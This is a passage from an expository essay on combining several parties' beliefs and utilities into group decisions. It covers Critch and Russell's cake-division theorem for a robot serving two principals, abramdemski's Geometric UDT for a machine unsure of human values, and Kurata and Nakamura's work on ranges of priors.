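| Person 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Group | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |

Person 1 is indifferent between f and g, and person 2 prefers f, but the group prefers g. Brandl thinks the group need not follow its members here, because their reasons for liking f are incompatible. Each expects f to lead to the outcome the other likes least. If they shared a belief, whatever it was, they could not both prefer f. The economist Philippe Mongin also proved that if a group respects agreements of this kind and has a single prior and utility function, its preferences must copy those of one member, unless all the members share a prior or all share a utility function.

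### Parties who disagree about the facts

Critch respects these agreements and gives up the single prior. In his example, which also appears in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. In the later version, Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

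If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. The robot can't do this by applying fixed weights after it sees the cake. Whatever the colour, it would give everything to Bob if Alice's weight were below 1/3, split the cake if her weight were between 1/3 and 2/3, and give everything to Alice if her weight were above 2/3. Critch and Russell show that even breaking ties by colour would leave Alice or Bob expecting less than 27.

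Their theorem is the one we met earlier, which multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the group observes. To prove it, they imagine a single agent who is unsure which of two stories is true. In one, the world works as Alice believes and Alice's utility is what matters. In the other, the world works as Bob believes and Bob's utility matters. If the agent gives these stories probabilities w₁ and w₂, a policy's expected utility is

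w₁ × (its value by Alice's beliefs) + w₂ × (its value by Bob's beliefs).

By the hyperplane argument, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises this sum for some w₁ and w₂. It is therefore optimal for the imaginary agent, who would update the two probabilities by Bayes' rule. This updating shifts the weights. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

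(The converse needs care. Critch and Russell allow a weight of zero, and a policy that scores highest under such weights may be dominated, like the trader's load with the unplugged freezer. Critch's earlier paper avoids the problem with a weaker definition, which rejects a policy only if another is better for both parties.)

In the earlier example, the parties gave rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and rain changed equal weights to (3/4, 1/4). Starting weights of (1/5, 4/5) would become 0.18 and 0.24, which rescale to (3/7, 4/7). In both cases the ratio of the first weight to the second triples, from 1:1 to 3:1 and from 1:4 to 3:4.

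In the cake example, the starting weights, which the theorem leaves open, decide which policy the robot follows:

| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 | all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | split | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | all to Alice | split | 29 | 18 |
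| Above 18/19 | all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

The table leaves out the policy of always splitting the cake because it isn't Pareto optimal by their own beliefs. Brandl's rule still recommends it. Averaging the beliefs gives each colour a probability of 1/2, and with utilities scaled from 0 to 1, the two halves are worth 4/3 in total, while a whole cake is worth only 1.

Whatever the true probability of a red cake, the bet yields a total of 30 and the split yields 40. At least one of Alice and Bob must therefore be wrong to expect 27 from the bet. An outsider who cares about what they actually get has a good reason to split the cake. But Alice and Bob have a reason to choose the bet, because each trusts their own prediction and has already taken the other's opinion into account.

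The parties may not want to honour the contract afterwards. If one party assigns each observation three times the probability that the other does, ten observations change equal weights to about 59,000 to 1. abramdemski concedes that this could be too harsh, because someone who gets nothing from the arrangement has no reason to keep cooperating. Critch and Russell likewise say that such contracts could help negotiations if the parties remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled.

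### Bargaining between hypotheses

abramdemski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, uses bargaining to choose a prior for a single agent. His example is a machine that has to serve human values but doesn't yet know what they are. It thinks that people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and it will soon find out which. In either world it can make rainbows worth 100 or puppies worth 90.

If people care only about their own world, the best plan is to make whatever they turn out to value. But suppose that people who value rainbows also care about rainbows in the world where people value puppies, and vice versa. abramdemski calls such values "nosy neighbors". The scores are then:

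| Plan | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

A machine that follows updateless decision theory compares the averages in advance and always makes rainbows, even after it learns that people value puppies.

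Geometric UDT treats the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. Their fallback is what a machine that updated on the evidence would do. Here, that machine would make what people value, which yields (100, 90). Geometric UDT has the machine maximise the product of the two hypotheses' gains over this fallback. In this example no plan or mixture is better for both hypotheses, so the machine keeps to the fallback.

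In other cases a trade can raise the score under both hypotheses. Suppose the rainbow-valuing world could yield puppies worth 120, and the puppy-valuing world could yield rainbows worth 150. Making puppies in the rainbow-valuing world and rainbows in the puppy-valuing world would then score (150, 120), which is better than (100, 90) under both hypotheses, and Geometric UDT would choose it.

The chosen policy is Pareto optimal, so it is optimal under some prior. abramdemski calls this the fair prior, to distinguish it from the honest prior that represents the machine's beliefs. For (100, 90) in the table, the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19 instead of 1/2. Taylor's objection applies here too, because all four plans tie under that prior, with an expected value of about 94.7.

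The proposal leaves several choices open. abramdemski says he chose Nash's rule mostly out of habit. The result can also depend on how the machine divides up its hypotheses. If it counted the puppy hypothesis as two identical parties, the agreement in the trading example would move from (150, 120) to about (133, 130). He suggests weighting each hypothesis by its probability, which removes this effect. A commenter noticed that the product of two losses is also positive. Making nothing would score (0, 0), a loss of 100 for one hypothesis and 90 for the other, and the product of 9,000 would beat the 1,500 from trading. The rule therefore has to exclude plans that score below the fallback.

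A more serious problem arises if one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another. Any gain under one is a loss under the other, so every acceptable plan has zero gain under both, which makes the product of the gains zero. The machine is then indifferent between the fallback and plans that are better under every other hypothesis. If every hypothesis has an opposite, there are no Pareto improvements. abramdemski expects this to be common with machine learning and suggests requiring Pareto optimality only for some coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes the true human values.

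Another commenter questioned the motive for the proposal, arguing that if people don't care which world their rainbows or puppies are in, the machine should make rainbows, since they take fewer resources to make. abramdemski agrees if the even odds describe a person's actual preferences. If they describe uncertainty about which values are true, he argues that Geometric UDT is better by the true values, whatever they are. That is right compared with the fallback, but not compared with always making rainbows, which scores 200 instead of 100 if people value rainbows. The proposal protects against scoring 0, and someone has to decide how much expected value to give up for that protection.

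### Combining ranges of probabilities

Each member of a group may accept a range of probabilities, like the trader who regards any p from 0.4 to 0.6 as reasonable. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, ask what the group should then believe. They start from the condition that if no member thinks X is at least as good as Y, the group shouldn't think so either.

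This condition is too strong, even when all the members accept the same range of probabilities. Suppose a reform would pay Ann 30 in state A and cost her 70 in state B, and would do the reverse for Bob. Both accept any probability of state A from 0.2 to 0.8. Ann's expected payoff from the reform is 10 if that probability is 0.8, and Bob's is 10 if it is 0.2, so neither is sure that the status quo is at least as good. But their average payoff from the reform is −20 in both states, so a group that weighted them equally would be sure that the status quo is at least as good. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if the members' tastes are varied enough, the condition forces the group to ignore someone's tastes unless all the members share one exact prior.

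They therefore apply the condition only where the members agree in their tastes. For each combination of priors, one from each member, the group must then accept at least one weighted average. Suppose the reform pays both Ann and Bob 30 in state A and costs both 70 in state B. Ann accepts probabilities of state A from 0.6 to 0.8, and Bob accepts 0.2 to 0.3. The group's range must include a weighted average of Ann's lowest prior, 0.6, and Bob's highest, 0.3, so it must include some number from 0.3 to 0.6.

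An earlier result by the economist Eric Danan and colleagues limits the group's range to between 0.2 and 0.8 if the group also follows its members whenever they share tastes and agree that one option is at least as good as another. When all the members start with the same range, the two conditions together determine the group's range. Ann and Bob's group can still adopt the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8, which leaves many options unranked, or a single number such as 0.4 or 0.6. It would refuse an even bet on state A at 0.4 but accept it at 0.6.
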